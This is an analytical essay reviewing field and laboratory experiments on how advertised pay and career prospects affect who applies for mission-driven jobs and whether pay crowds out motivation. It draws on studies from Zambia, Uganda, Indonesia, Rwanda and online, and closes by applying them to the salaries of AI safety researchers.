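The Zambian experiment did follow recruits into the job. In 2010, Zambia's Ministry of Health was creating the position of community health assistant to replace the volunteers and charity workers who provided basic care in remote areas. It planned to hire two assistants for each of 167 communities. They would visit households four days a week to give advice and refer sick people to clinics. Oriana Bandiera, one of the economists, told the AEA that the ministry's director of research wanted to know whether a place on its career ladder would attract "people with less sense of community".

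Ashraf and colleagues randomly assigned 48 districts, half to each of two posters with the same layout and entry requirements. One poster listed future careers such as nurse and clinical officer, and promised contact with medical experts. The other listed benefits such as preventing illness among family and neighbours and becoming a respected local leader. *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2014), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that the first poster's caption read "Become a community health worker to gain skills and boost your career!" and the second's began "Want to serve your community?"

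The posters showed no wage because the government hadn't yet set one. It later settled on $290 a month, compared with $530 for a newly qualified nurse and $1,625 for a resident doctor. Advertising a career therefore partly meant advertising higher pay, but only later and only for people who won promotion. By 2019, only 5 of the original 307 assistants had applied for the training that leads to higher posts.

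To isolate the effect of selection, Ashraf and colleagues told all recruits about the same promotion ladder during the year they trained together, so that both groups had the same incentives in the job. To check that this had worked, they gave each recruit 50 beans to divide among cards naming possible benefits of the job. On arrival, recruits from the career districts put 16 per cent of their beans on a good future career, compared with 12 per cent for those from the service districts. Nearly two years later, the figures were 16 and 15 per cent.

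A remaining possible flaw is that recruits from the service districts may have worked less hard because they disliked discovering that they had joined a career ladder. Such disappointment would probably have faded or driven some people to leave, but only 4 per cent of these recruits dropped out during training, and the gap between the two groups' work was about the same in each of the first three six-month periods.

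### Who applied and who got the job

| Measure | Applicants, career poster | Applicants, service poster | Chosen, career poster | Chosen, service poster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School exam score | 24.8 | 23.3 | 27.2 | 25.6 |
| Aims for a higher-ranked health job | 25% | 19% | 36% | 25% |
| Prosociality | 2.34 | 2.51 | 2.55 | 2.55 |

The career poster attracted applicants with better exam results, more background in science and more ambition, and these differences were too large to put down to chance. The evidence on prosociality is weaker. The gap of 0.17 is about a quarter of a standard deviation, which would matter if it were real. But the researchers randomised only 48 districts, and applicants from the same district tend to resemble each other. If the posters had no effect on prosociality, chance would still produce a gap at least this large 25% to 40% of the time, depending on the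 statistical method.

The two papers on the experiment differ on whether advertising career opportunities attracted less prosocial applicants. In the 2014 version, Ashraf and colleagues reported the answers to two questions about community ties separately. About 84 per cent of applicants in both groups chose the picture in which "self" and "community" overlapped most. About 51 per cent in the career districts planned to stay in the community, against 57 per cent in the service districts, a gap that could easily be chance. They concluded that the career poster had not displaced prosocial applicants. The 2020 paper combines the two answers into one measure and says that career opportunities attract applicants who are less prosocial. The average on this measure was lower in the career districts, but the data don't establish the paper's claim.

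In the 2020 paper, Ashraf and colleagues also say that the trade-off exists only among less talented applicants, as their model predicts. When they ranked the applicants for each post by exam score, the top three were about equally prosocial in both groups, while lower-ranked applicants were less prosocial in the career districts. These estimates are imprecise too, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the groups were equally prosocial at every rank.

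Five-member panels with a fair amount of local knowledge chose among the applicants. Each panel had a district health official, someone from the nearby health centre and three members of a neighbourhood health committee. An applicant with no particular strengths had about a 9 per cent chance of selection. Having one of the three best exam results for the post added 15 to 19 percentage points. Ambition for a higher-ranked job, a trait that worried the ministry, added 6 to 11 points, while being among the three most prosocial applicants added only 3 to 7.

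The people they chose were equally prosocial in the two groups. To see how much of this was the panels' doing, Ashraf and colleagues simulated 1,000 random draws from each pool of applicants. The typical draw had an average prosociality of 2.46 in the career districts and 2.54 in the service districts. So the panels' choices closed a small gap, and did so almost entirely by picking more prosocial people in the career districts. They gave little direct weight to prosociality there, so most of the improvement probably came from choosing applicants who were strong in other ways. (The government then replaced 68 of the men whom the panels had nominated with women, to balance the sexes, so the final recruits were not exactly the panels' first choices.)

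A test with real money supports the finding for recruits. When they arrived for training, each received 25,000 kwacha, about $5 or half a day's pay, and could privately donate any of it to the local hospital. Recruits from the career districts gave an average of 4,047 kwacha, and those from the service districts gave 3,944. They already had their places, so they had less reason than applicants to pretend to be generous, and any donation came out of money they could have kept.

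The recruits did differ in their stated goals. When asked whether their main goal was to serve the community or advance their careers, 86 per cent of those from the career districts chose service, compared with 94 per cent of the others. The career-district recruits also scored higher on a questionnaire about career ambition. They cared about both their careers and their communities, although people who use the word "careerist" often assume that someone must choose between the two.

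### Differences in the work

Over 18 months, assistants from the service districts made an average of 319 household visits each. Those from the career districts made 94 more, or 29 per cent. They also organised about 37 community meetings per health post, compared with 20 in the service districts. The paper calls this twice as many, but the increase is closer to 85 per cent.

Assistants reported their own visits by text message, so keen recruits could have reported visits they didn't make. But the reports matched the ministry's records fairly well, and families whose assistants reported more visits were more likely to remember a visit. The extra visits lasted as long as the others, about 34 minutes. Assistants from the career districts reached more households and also visited the same households more often. They worked similar hours to the other group, so they seem to have organised their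 time better, which matters where families live far apart on bad roads. About 82 per cent of each group were still reporting visits after their first year.

The number of women giving birth at health centres rose by 30 per cent in the career districts relative to the service districts. Visits for children under five rose by 24 per cent and polio vaccinations by 20 per cent. These figures don't depend on the assistants' honesty because other staff compiled them. The 30 per cent increase is similar to the increase at clinics in Rwanda and Cambodia that were paid for results.

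Ashraf and colleagues also sent their own interviewers to 738 households with young children. In the service districts, 21 per cent of the children they weighed were underweight. The share in the career districts was 5.3 percentage points lower, a relative difference of 25 per cent. This is the most striking result in the paper but one of the least precise, since the chance of seeing such a gap without a real effect was between 6 and 11 per cent. More children in the career districts had their vaccinations on schedule, and fewer had a recent cough, but rates of fever and diarrhoea were not clearly different. The average across all the health measures was clearly better in the career districts, which is stronger evidence than any single measure.

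The ministry probably couldn't have found the same people by using the service poster with a stricter entry requirement. Ashraf and colleagues tried to predict each assistant's visits from the traits they had measured, but these accounted for only 44 per cent of the difference between the groups. The rest came from qualities that neither the exam results nor the questionnaires captured.

### How far the Zambian result reaches

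A nurse or doctor can help more people than a community health assistant can, so someone may want promotion for the patients' sake, as Ashraf and colleagues acknowledge. An extra $200 a month doesn't have this appeal, so the career poster might have attracted more prosocial people than a poster advertising higher pay would have.

The experiment also had no neutral poster. The researchers compared an advertisement about careers with one about service, which community health programmes usually stressed. Both posters advertised a benefit, so that the difference between them wouldn't reflect the effect of simply advertising one. As a result, the researchers can't tell how much of the difference came from adding the career message and how much from leaving out the service one. A poster that stressed both might have done better than either.

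Ashraf and colleagues name three conditions for expecting the same result elsewhere. Applicants must know that the work has social value, the people selecting them must be able to recognise ability, and able people must have alternatives that reward their ability better than the job does. Whether Zambia met the third condition is debatable. Just over half of the people with the necessary schooling had no paid work, and many of the others had low-skilled jobs. The most able may still have had good alternatives, but the data on applicants' occupations are too coarse to show whether they did.

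The ministry's gain was also close to a net gain for the country, because assistants came from the communities they served and recruiting well in one place didn't take staff from another. By contrast, an employer that hires from a similar organisation may improve its own work at the other's expense.

### Reading the two results together

In Mexico, a higher salary attracted more able applicants, who scored no lower on the main motivation questionnaire, although fewer had done charity work. In Zambia, a poster advertising career prospects attracted applicants who were more able but less prosocial on average. The difference in prosociality may have been due to chance, and it did not appear among the people hired, who were selected in a way that favoured talent.

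The contrast between the two applicant pools may come partly from how the drives measured motivation. The Mexican questionnaire asked about public service in general, while the Zambian measure partly depended on whether applicants meant to stay in their village, which may have lowered ambitious applicants' scores. The Mexican drive also varied the wage while keeping the description of the work the same, whereas the Zambian drive left out the appeal to serve in half the districts.

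For an employer, how each government hired matters more. The Mexican programme drew names at random from everyone who passed a basic test, so its recruits were only as motivated as the pool, whose motivation fortunately did not fall. If the Zambian ministry had hired this way, its staff in the career districts would probably have been slightly less prosocial. Its panels avoided this while selecting mainly for ability, which is easier to judge from an exam result than commitment is from an interview.

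## When has higher advertised pay put motivated people off?

*Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) reports an experiment in Uganda with a less welcome result than those in Mexico and Zambia. When recruiters quoted higher earnings for a village health job, more women applied, but women who had volunteered in health work before were less likely to apply.

### One job, three leaflets

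BRAC, one of the world's largest development charities, was opening 15 branches in parts of Uganda where it had never worked, and it wanted health promoters in 315 villages. Promoters are local women who visit their neighbours, teach them about health and check on pregnant women and new mothers. BRAC pays them no wage, but they buy soap, salt, painkillers and similar goods from it below the market price and keep the profit from reselling them. The average promoter works about 15 hours a week.

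In a 2012 survey, existing promoters' monthly profits ranged from 7,000 to 200,000 Ugandan shillings (about $2 to $59), with an average of 30,000. Deserranno used these figures to design three leaflets that described the work identically, but one gave monthly earnings as "at least" 7,000 shillings, another as "an average of" 30,000 and the third as "up to" 200,000. All three statements were true. She assigned the leaflets to villages at random, so women in different villages expected different earnings from the same job.

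BRAC recruits promoters from its microfinance groups, which had about 15 literate members each in these villages. An officer arrived unannounced at a group's weekly meeting. The members filled in a short questionnaire about their work, education and volunteering before they knew a job was on offer. Then they saw the leaflet, and each woman said in private whether she wanted to apply. This order avoids a weakness of the Mexican experiment, where applicants answered questions about their motivation after learning the wage. It also gave Deserranno data on the women who chose not to apply.

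### What the earnings figures implied about the job

Asking women what they thought of the job might have influenced whether they applied, so Deserranno surveyed 6,845 women in 231 other villages instead. Each woman saw one of the leaflets. Half then answered questions about what promoters earn, and half about what the job is like.

The leaflets changed expectations much less than one might assume from the figures. Compared with women who saw the lowest figure, those who saw the highest expected promoters to earn about 30 per cent more per hour, and those who saw the average figure expected only 8 per cent more.

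The highest figure also made the job look more commercial. According to J-PAL's research summary, *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 40.3 per cent of the comparison group thought promoters did the job mainly for private gain. The share was 6.9 percentage points higher among women who saw the highest figure. These women also expected promoters to spend more of their time selling, but they didn't expect longer hours or harder work, and they were no less confident that they could do the job. The average figure had no clear effect on any of these impressions.

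Past volunteers and other women changed their view of the job by about the same amount. If the two groups then decided differently about applying, it was probably because the volunteers minded the commercial side more.

The wording may have mattered as well as the amounts, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. "Up to 200,000 shillings" sounds like an advertisement for commission sales, and a fixed wage worth the same on average might have given a different impression.

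### More applicants, fewer past volunteers

| Measure | "At least 7,000" | "An average of 30,000" | "Up to 200,000" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants per vacancy | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Recruits who quit within two years (approximate) | 19% | 27% | 33% |
| Supervisors' ratings, relative to the first group | n/a | −12% | −9% |

The highest figure attracted 36 per cent more applicants than the lowest. It also reduced past health volunteers' chance of applying by the same percentage, according to the thesis. Women who owned a shop or had sold health products became more likely to apply. The higher figure therefore diluted the pool and put off some of the people BRAC most wanted.

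The result for past volunteers depends on few people. About 7 per cent of the women in the survey on impressions had volunteered in health work, and according to the thesis, the two samples were similar in this respect. If the share was the same among the 4,863 potential applicants, about 110 past volunteers saw each leaflet. Deserranno also registered the trial in December 2016, four years after the recruitment, so the registry can't show which measures of motivation she had planned to use.

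A broader measure supports the finding, though. Roughly 30 per cent of women said a job's effect on the community mattered most, ahead of money or respect. These women were more likely than others to apply when they saw the lowest pay figure, but not when they saw the highest. A village was 14 per cent less likely to have at least one such applicant with the highest figure.

The thesis reports, implausibly, that women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. If those women made up about nine-tenths of the potential applicants, tripling their application rate would have raised total applications by far more than 36 per cent. The claim may reflect the statistical adjustments, but it can't be true of the raw numbers.

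The higher figure helped BRAC fill posts. BRAC hired 105 promoters in the villages shown the highest figure and 95 in those shown the lowest. But the extra applicants were no better educated and earned no more elsewhere, so BRAC didn't get the gain in ability that the Mexican government got from paying more.

BRAC's officers chose among the applicants after a quick interview. They had been told to favour educated women who valued the job's effect on the village. They tended to pick more prosocial women, but usually had only two or three applicants to choose from. When training began two months later, each recruit received 3,500 shillings and could privately give some of it to a charity that distributes free bednets. Those recruited with the highest advertised figure gave 55 per cent less than those recruited with the lowest. They may have given less because the leaflet had led them to think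 of the job as a business. But that can't explain their answers to the earlier questionnaire, and these recruits were also 32 per cent less likely to have volunteered in health work.

### Did recruits quit because they were disappointed?

Over two years, 27 per cent of the promoters dropped out. The dropout rate was about 14 percentage points higher among those recruited with the highest figure than among those recruited with the lowest. This more than cancelled the advantage in hiring. On these numbers, about 70 of the 105 recruited with the highest figure were still working after two years, compared with about 77 of the 95 recruited with the lowest.

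Disappointment is an obvious explanation. When training began, recruits who had seen the highest figure expected to earn about 73 per cent more than those who had seen the lowest, but the job was the same for everyone. Active promoters later made an average of 42,000 shillings a month from sales, and none made 200,000. A woman who had hoped for much more had a good reason to leave, even if she cared deeply about her neighbours' health.

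Deserranno accepts that disappointment would make people quit, but argues that most of the difference in quitting came from who had joined. When she held recruits' prosociality constant, the effect of the leaflets on quitting shrank by 40 per cent and was no longer statistically significant.

This supports a weaker conclusion than Deserranno's. Forty per cent of 14 points is less than 6, so more than 8 points of the gap remain. With only 301 recruits, a real effect of that size could easily fail to reach significance. But donations and past volunteering are imperfect measures of prosociality, and better ones might account for more of the gap. Deserranno also warns in a footnote that the adjusted figures aren't causal estimates, because the leaflets themselves affected how prosocial the recruits were.

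In another test, she used seven hypothetical gambles to find out which recruits most disliked losses. If disappointment explained the result, these recruits should have been especially likely to quit after seeing the highest figure. They weren't, which is some evidence for her view, although such gambles are a crude guide to how someone will react to a poor income.

Selection and disappointment probably worked together. Recruits who had donated more were less bothered by earning less than they had expected, especially in the early months. The highest advertised figure therefore attracted people who were more easily disappointed, and they then earned less than they had expected. An employer that pays the high salary it advertises would avoid that disappointment, so the Ugandan quitting rates are a poor guide to its own.

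Promoters recruited with the highest advertised pay visited fewer households and did fewer checks on pregnant women and new mothers, but made about the same profit from sales. However, these totals count promoters who quit as doing no work. Among those still active, the differences were in the same direction but mostly too uncertain to rely on.

A survey of households a year after recruitment gives better evidence about the promoters' work. BRAC asks promoters to give priority to families with a pregnant woman or young children, whose visits take longer. These families were 11 percentage points more likely than others to have had a visit in villages that saw the lowest pay figure, but no more likely in villages that saw the highest. The difference remained when Deserranno looked only at promoters who hadn't quit. It could still come partly from disappointed promoters trying to make up their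 income, but it is consistent with the leaflet having attracted people with different priorities.

J-PAL reports that BRAC has since changed its recruitment to emphasise that the job is a volunteer position and to play down the money. Because few promoters earn much, this should at least disappoint fewer of them.

### A higher salary with nothing to infer

*Pro-social motivation, effort and the call to public service* (Banuri and Keefer, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in Indonesia in which 187 university students, already familiar with the work, chose between two short jobs. Both involved the dull task of dragging sliders to the middle of a computer screen. In the "private" job, students earned 100 tokens (about nine cents) for each slider. In the "public" job, they earned a flat salary, and each slider earned 100 tokens for the Indonesian Red Cross.

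Banuri and Keefer randomly offered students a salary of either 1,400 or 2,200 tokens a round for the public job. Even at the higher salary, about 90 per cent of students could earn more in the private job. The students had already tried both jobs, so they could learn nothing new about the work from the salary. Earlier, each student had received 2,000 tokens and decided how much to give to the Red Cross. Banuri and Keefer used this gift to measure motivation, and it matched the mission of the public job exactly.

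| Students who chose the public job | Low salary | High salary |
|---|---|---|
| Had given more than average | 11 of 24 (46%) | 16 of 36 (44%) |
| Had given the average or less | 13 of 68 (19%) | 21 of 59 (36%) |

The higher salary attracted less generous students without clearly putting off the generous ones. But the experiment included so few people that it could have missed a sizeable drop among the generous students.

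If both groups had contained the same proportion of generous students, the generous share of those choosing the public job would have fallen from about 53 per cent at the low salary to about 37 per cent at the high one. The actual share fell only from 46 to 43 per cent because, by chance, the group offered the high salary had more generous students to begin with.

The higher salary didn't attract more able students, because those who were quickest with the sliders still had the most to gain from the private job. In a separate unpaid round for the charity, the most generous students completed about 1.4 more sliders in two minutes than the least generous. But Banuri and Keefer found no significant difference in effort between students who joined at the higher salary and those who joined at the lower one. The experiment involved a few dollars and a few minutes' work, so it is better evidence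 about the mechanism than about how large the effect would be in a career.

### Why the results differ

Reviewers haven't settled on a general answer. IZA World of Labor's *Are workers motivated by the greater good?* concludes from randomised trials that pay and career prospects can attract productive public-sector staff without necessarily lowering motivation. It adds that emphasising the social side of a public job may not be a good way to recruit motivated people. *Wage expectations and access to healthcare occupations* (Bernhofer, Fedele and Tonin, 2025) describes the evidence on applicants' altruism as ambiguous, and its review still relies on the experiments in Uganda, Mexico and Zambia.

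No single experiment has varied how well people know the job, the size of the pay difference, the range of ability among candidates and how the employer chooses among them, so any explanation of the conflicting results is interpretation.

The best explanation for why motivated women stayed away in Uganda seems to be that they knew little about the job. Deserranno points out that the Mexican and Zambian posts were salaried government jobs with a well-known recruiter and only one type of task. The job's novelty can't fully explain the difference, since the Zambian post was new too. But the Ugandan women had also never dealt with BRAC, and the job was partly selling, so they took the earnings figure as a sign of what they would mostly be doing. The Indonesian students didn't need to infer the work from the pay. A direct test would be to tell Ugandan women how promoters divide their time and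 see whether the highest earnings figure still puts off past volunteers.

Bernhofer and colleagues' own experiment also involved familiar occupations. They studied 408 Italians preparing for entrance exams in medicine, nursing and similar fields, and told half of them the true starting wage about four weeks before the exam. Most had underestimated it, and those who learned that it was higher than they thought did better in the exam. The benefit was no larger for selfish students than for altruistic ones, as measured by how much they gave to charity in a dictator game. However, these students had already chosen their field, so the experiment provides little evidence about whom higher pay would attract to it.

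The size of the pay difference mattered within Uganda, where only the highest figure changed what women thought of the job, but it explains less about the contrast between countries. In the survey on impressions, the leaflet with the highest pay raised expected hourly earnings by about 30 per cent, close to the 33 per cent difference between the two Mexican wages. In Indonesia, the higher salary was 57 per cent above the lower one and still didn't clearly deter generous students. A raise may put off people who don't understand the job even if a larger one would be harmless to people who do.

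Differences in ability partly explain whether employers gained abler recruits in return for any loss of motivation. The Mexican and Zambian recruitment drives reached people whose abilities varied enough for better terms to attract stronger candidates. BRAC recruited only from literate members of village microfinance groups, who had fairly similar education and earnings. In Indonesia, ability varied, but the higher salary was too low to attract the quickest students. Banuri and Keefer also suggest that abler people in Mexico, unlike the abler students in their own study, may have been more motivated, so that higher pay attracted both ability and motivation.

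An employer's selection process can limit the damage, but only if good candidates are still available. In Zambia, panels chose equally prosocial recruits whichever poster had attracted them. BRAC's officers also valued prosocial applicants, yet how prosocial their recruits were differed sharply between leaflets. When a post has two or three applicants, losing one committed woman may leave no similar candidate to choose.

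An experiment in Sierra Leone suggests that changing who chooses the worker may not help much in such small places. Voors, Humphreys and colleagues, in *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, studied the recruitment of animal health workers in about 360 villages after the Ebola epidemic. In some villages a public meeting chose the worker, and in others the paramount chief and state officials did. Workers chosen in these two ways performed almost identically, whereas monitoring by villagers and payment for results both improved performance. But the villagers and the chief put forward different candidates in only 100 villages. Elsewhere they often named the same person, or one side named nobody, which left no real choice to test. The experiment also didn't vary the pay or the appeal that applicants saw, so it can't show whether higher pay would have changed who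 came forward.

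## Does pay weaken the motivation of people already in the job?

High pay might also weaken the motivation of committed people after they join, an effect called crowding out. Psychologists and economists have argued about this effect for more than fifty years, but most of their evidence comes from experiments with small payments for particular tasks, which are quite unlike a researcher's salary.

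### Blood donors and puzzles

Richard Titmuss, a British social researcher, argued in 1970 that paying blood donors could reduce the supply of blood. He compared national systems and didn't run an experiment. Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson later ran one, in which they invited 238 people to join a donor programme. Some would get no payment, some about $7, and some about $7 that they could pass on to a cancer charity. The economists Bénabou and Tirole, in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (2006), give the share who agreed:

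| Offer | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 52% | 28% |
| About $7 | 30% | 37% |
| About $7, with the option of giving it to charity | 53% | 33% |

The payment seems to have put off many of the women, and the option to give it away reversed the effect. The rise among men was small enough to be due to chance. Each figure in the table is based on only about 40 people, so the true effects could be much larger or smaller.

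The psychologist Edward Deci found something similar when he gave college students an interesting puzzle and paid only some of them to work on it. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2003) reports that in a later free period, when nobody was paid, the students who had never received money played with the puzzle significantly more and said they were more interested in it.

Deci's design has become the standard test, partly because it separates crowding out from selection. He decided who got the money, so the paid students hadn't chosen the task for the pay.

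### How large is the effect in the laboratory?

Deci and two colleagues later combined 128 such studies in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999). Their main outcome was how much people continued the task once they were free to stop. Rewards for taking part reduced this by 0.40 standard deviations, rewards for finishing by 0.36 and rewards for doing well by 0.28. At a reduction of 0.40, about two-thirds of unrewarded people continued more than the average rewarded person did.

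The effects on self-reported interest were much smaller, at 0.15 for taking part and 0.17 for finishing. A student who puts the puzzle down after being paid may therefore like it almost as much as before, but feel that the job is over.

Other psychologists have disputed the finding. Judy Cameron and David Pierce pooled the evidence in 1994 and concluded that rewards do not reduce intrinsic motivation overall, and that teachers therefore had no reason to resist reward schemes in the classroom. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001) replied that this analysis was badly flawed, partly because it mixed dull tasks with interesting ones, and a reward can hardly reduce interest that was never there. *Negative Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation* (2013), a sceptical review, lists two theories, one of which Deci helped to develop, under which rewards can increase motivation in some conditions.

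Employers mostly care about performance, which Deci's free period doesn't measure. Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford (2014) pooled 183 studies covering about 212,000 people and found that motivated people performed better whether or not they also had incentives, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.45. Motivation predicted performance more strongly when rewards were only loosely tied to performance, as a basic salary is, than when they depended on it directly. It also predicted the quality of work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted the quantity. These are correlations, but they suggest that an employer that needs careful work and pays a flat salary depends heavily on its staff's motivation.

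### What a bonus tells the worker

Bénabou and Tirole's 2003 paper explains how a reward could reduce motivation even in a rational person. An employer often knows more than the worker about how hard or unpleasant a task is. If she expects him to find it unappealing, she has more reason to offer a bonus. He can work this out, so he takes the bonus as a sign that the task is hard or unpleasant and that she doesn't trust him to do it willingly.

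Suppose a worker values completing a task at 10 and rates the effort it will take at 8, so he would do it unpaid. His employer offers a bonus of 5. He takes the bonus as a sign that the task is harder than he thought and raises his estimate of the effort to 12. He still does it, because the task and the bonus together are worth 15 to him. But if the employer later asks him to do a similar task without a bonus, he refuses, because 10 is less than 12.

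In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a larger bonus always makes effort more likely while it is on offer, and the damage to motivation appears once the bonus ends. This fits the results of Deci's experiment with students solving puzzles, and of programmes that paid people to lose weight, stop smoking or wear seat belts. In those programmes, people offered rewards did better at first than people who weren't, but worse in the long run.

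The effect requires the employer to know something the worker doesn't. An experienced safety researcher usually understands her research problem better than her director does, so she would learn little about it from a bonus. A new graduate who has never done the work could learn more. The employer must also be more inclined to offer rewards for unattractive work. If the employer mainly rewarded people expected to succeed, a bonus would show confidence in the worker and could increase motivation.

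The model also implies that workplace data can be misleading. If employers offer the largest bonuses for jobs nobody wants, people with large bonuses will often work less willingly than others, even where the bonus has made them work harder than they would have without it.

### Doing good for money

That explanation doesn't fit blood donation very well, since most people know what giving blood involves. In their 2006 paper, Bénabou and Tirole offer an explanation based on reputation. People like to be seen as generous, and to see themselves that way, but a reward makes it harder to tell whether they acted from generosity or for the money.

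In a simplified version of their model, a person's effort is

effort = (π + my + r) / k.

Here π is mission motivation, y is the reward for each unit of effort, m is how much the person cares about money, and k is how quickly effort gets harder as the person does more. r is the value of the better reputation that a little more effort brings. A reward adds m × y but usually reduces r, so it increases effort only if m × y is larger than the fall in r.

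Someone with π = 4, m = 1 and k = 1, whose r is 3 when she works unpaid, puts in an effort of 7. A reward of 2 makes her motives look doubtful and cuts r to 0.5, so her effort falls to 6.5. A reward of 5 might cut r to zero, but her effort would still rise to 9. A small reward can therefore produce less effort than either no reward or a large one. In an experiment that Bénabou and Tirole cite, people paid a small amount for each correct answer on an IQ test did worse than people paid nothing, but this loss disappeared when the payment was large enough.

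Mission motivation doesn't change in this model. The person in the example works less for a reward of 2 only because the reward makes her good deeds less impressive. An employer who saw her effort drop might wrongly conclude that the money had made her care less about the cause.

### Why a salary is different

A fixed salary doesn't depend on effort, so y is zero whatever a researcher earns. She does have to take the job and stay in it to be paid, so the reputational argument applies to those decisions. A researcher who turned down a frontier lab to earn $150,000 has given her friends and herself good evidence that she cares about the mission. The evidence is weaker if she earns $400,000. She might then feel less attached to the job, but it isn't obvious why she would check her results less carefully.

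She could also recover some of that evidence by giving away part of her salary, as the women in the blood experiment could with their $7.

A high salary can even increase a worker's confidence. Bénabou and Tirole show that an employer can use a fixed payment to signal that she expects a worker to do well, because she would lose money by paying a large sum up front to someone likely to fail. In their model, an employer who wants to protect a worker's motivation may therefore offer a smaller bonus, a larger salary, or both.

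The laboratory evidence mostly concerns bonuses too. All three effects that Deci and his colleagues reported came from rewards for doing something. Rewards that people received whether or not they did the task had no significant effect, although few studies had tested them.

### Teachers in Rwanda

In *Recruitment, effort, and retention effects of performance contracts for civil servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2021) tested bonuses in real teaching jobs. Their experiment could distinguish a change in teachers' effort from a change in who became a teacher. They worked with the Rwandan government as it recruited primary school teachers in 18 local labour markets. In seven markets, advertisements offered every teacher an extra 20,000 francs a year. In another seven, they offered 100,000 francs (about $136, or 15 per cent of a year's salary) to the best-performing fifth of teachers. The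 remaining four had a mixture. The two contracts cost the same on average, so the experiment compared ways of paying rather than amounts.

Half of a teacher's performance score came from pupils' learning and half from attendance, lesson planning and classroom teaching.

After the recruits started work, the researchers randomly reassigned all 164 schools to one of the two contracts. Some teachers who had applied for the fixed payment now worked for the performance bonus, and vice versa, but nobody refused the change. Every recruit also got 80,000 francs for staying the year, so that the change would leave nobody worse off.

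If two groups of teachers answered different advertisements but worked under the same contract, a difference in their results should come from who joined. If the groups instead answered the same advertisement but worked under different contracts, a difference should come from how they responded to the pay. The table gives both effects of performance pay on pupils' learning, in standard deviations.

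| Effect of performance pay | First year | Second year | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through who joined | −0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Through how they worked | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.11 |

Only the second-year and two-year effects on how teachers worked are statistically significant. Teachers on performance pay were also more likely to be at school during unannounced inspections, by eight percentage points from a base of nearly 90 per cent.

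The researchers measured motivation by giving each recruit 2,000 francs to keep or spend on notebooks and pens for pupils. Recruits who had answered the performance-pay advertisements gave a share about 10 percentage points smaller than other recruits did, so the advertisements attracted less generous people. Their pupils still learned just as much as other recruits' pupils, and the amount a teacher gave was a poor predictor of her pupils' learning.

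The teachers played the same game again near the end of the second year, which provides a rare direct test of crowding out on the job. After adjusting for what they had given the first time, those who had worked under performance pay gave 4 percentage points less than those on the fixed payment. That gap is noticeable but modest compared with the 28 per cent that recruits at the fixed-payment schools had given on arrival. If performance pay had no real effect, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time.

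Leaver and colleagues treat this as weak evidence of crowding out, which seems fair. They found no difference in job satisfaction or plans to leave, and about 80 per cent of recruits stayed into the second year under either contract. Teachers who had applied for the fixed payment and then worked for the bonus viewed bonuses more favourably than any other group did. However, the researchers tested only academic learning, so they could have missed non-academic harm to pupils.

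### Hairdressers in Zambia

The Rwandan teachers were all salaried, and half their performance score came from an inspector's view of their ordinary teaching duties. Hairdressers who promote condoms to their customers are closer to volunteers, so they might be more sensitive to payment. In *A Field Experiment on Incentives for Prosocial Tasks*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Jack studied such a scheme run by a public health organisation in Zambia. They randomly assigned hairdressers and barbers to one of four contracts: a standard volunteer contract, a small commission, a large commission, or a non-financial reward (stars on a chart displayed in the shop).

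Hairdressers who could earn stars sold about twice as many condoms as the others, while neither commission had a significant effect on sales. The researchers concluded that the stars made hairdressers compare themselves with each other and drew on their commitment to the cause. In terms of the 2006 model, a public display of good work increases r.

They also found no sign that the money crowded out commitment, contrary to what the laboratory experiments suggest. But condoms were cheap, so even the large commission may have been too small to interest someone running a shop. The experiment is therefore better evidence that small payments can fail to increase volunteers' effort than that large payments don't weaken their commitment.

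### Doubling teachers' pay in Indonesia

*Double for Nothing* (2018) addresses the question of high salaries most directly, because it studies a permanent raise that didn't depend on performance. Indonesia was gradually doubling teachers' base pay as they became certified. From a representative sample of 360 schools, the researchers randomly chose 120 where eligible teachers would get the raise sooner. They then compared these schools with the others to measure how the raise affected teachers already in the job.

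The teachers were happier with their income, felt less financial stress and were less likely to hold a second job. After two and three years, their pupils had learned no more than pupils elsewhere, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out even a modest improvement.

Doubling the pay of existing teachers did not get more out of them, but their pupils didn't learn less, either. If the raise had badly damaged the teachers' motivation, one would expect at least some sign of it in the classroom after three years. The experiment looked only at teachers already employed, so it doesn't show whether the higher salary would eventually attract better ones.

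### Surprise raises online

A new experiment tests both selection and the effect of a pay rise. Herbst (2026), in *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, hired 3,030 people online to type sentences for five minutes. Most could choose between three cents per correct sentence and a fixed payment, which he set at random between the equivalent of $1.20 and $21 an hour. He then gave some of those who had accepted a lower fixed payment a surprise increase to the $21 rate.

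The increase didn't meaningfully change how much they typed. As in Indonesia, people who had already accepted the job didn't work harder or slow down after an unconditional raise.

The size of the original offer did affect who accepted it. Among people who ended up on $21 an hour, those who had accepted offers of $3 or less typed sentences worth $4.62 an hour, compared with $6.56 for those who had accepted $10.80 or more. Better typists could earn more from the piece rate, so it took a higher fixed offer to attract them. Age, job status and experience on the platform explained little of the difference, which suggests an employer couldn't have found the same people by looking at their profiles.

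Herbst estimates that fixed pay also reduced output by about 9 per cent compared with the piece rate. That loss came from removing the link between work and money, and paying a larger fixed amount didn't affect it. Typing for five minutes involves no mission, so the experiment can't show whether a raise would weaken someone's commitment to one.

### A raise for a safety researcher

A director who raises a researcher's salary from $150,000 to $400,000 shouldn't expect the researcher to work harder or assume that she will care less. The Indonesian and online experiments both found that unconditional raises had no effect on output, and the best evidence that pay weakens motivation comes from rewards for particular tasks rather than from raises.

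Even so, a general pay rise may bring a nonprofit little extra from existing staff, who receive most of the money. They may worry less about rent and take on less outside work, and some who would have left may stay. Any further improvement in its research has to come from the people it hires.

Unchanged output is also less reassuring for research than for teaching. Rwandan teachers' generosity hardly predicted their pupils' results, so an Indonesian teacher might have come to care less without any effect on test scores. Teachers have a timetable and a syllabus to follow even if they care less, whereas a safety researcher could stop checking her results carefully without her director noticing. None of these experiments involved researchers, or anyone on a salary close to $400,000.

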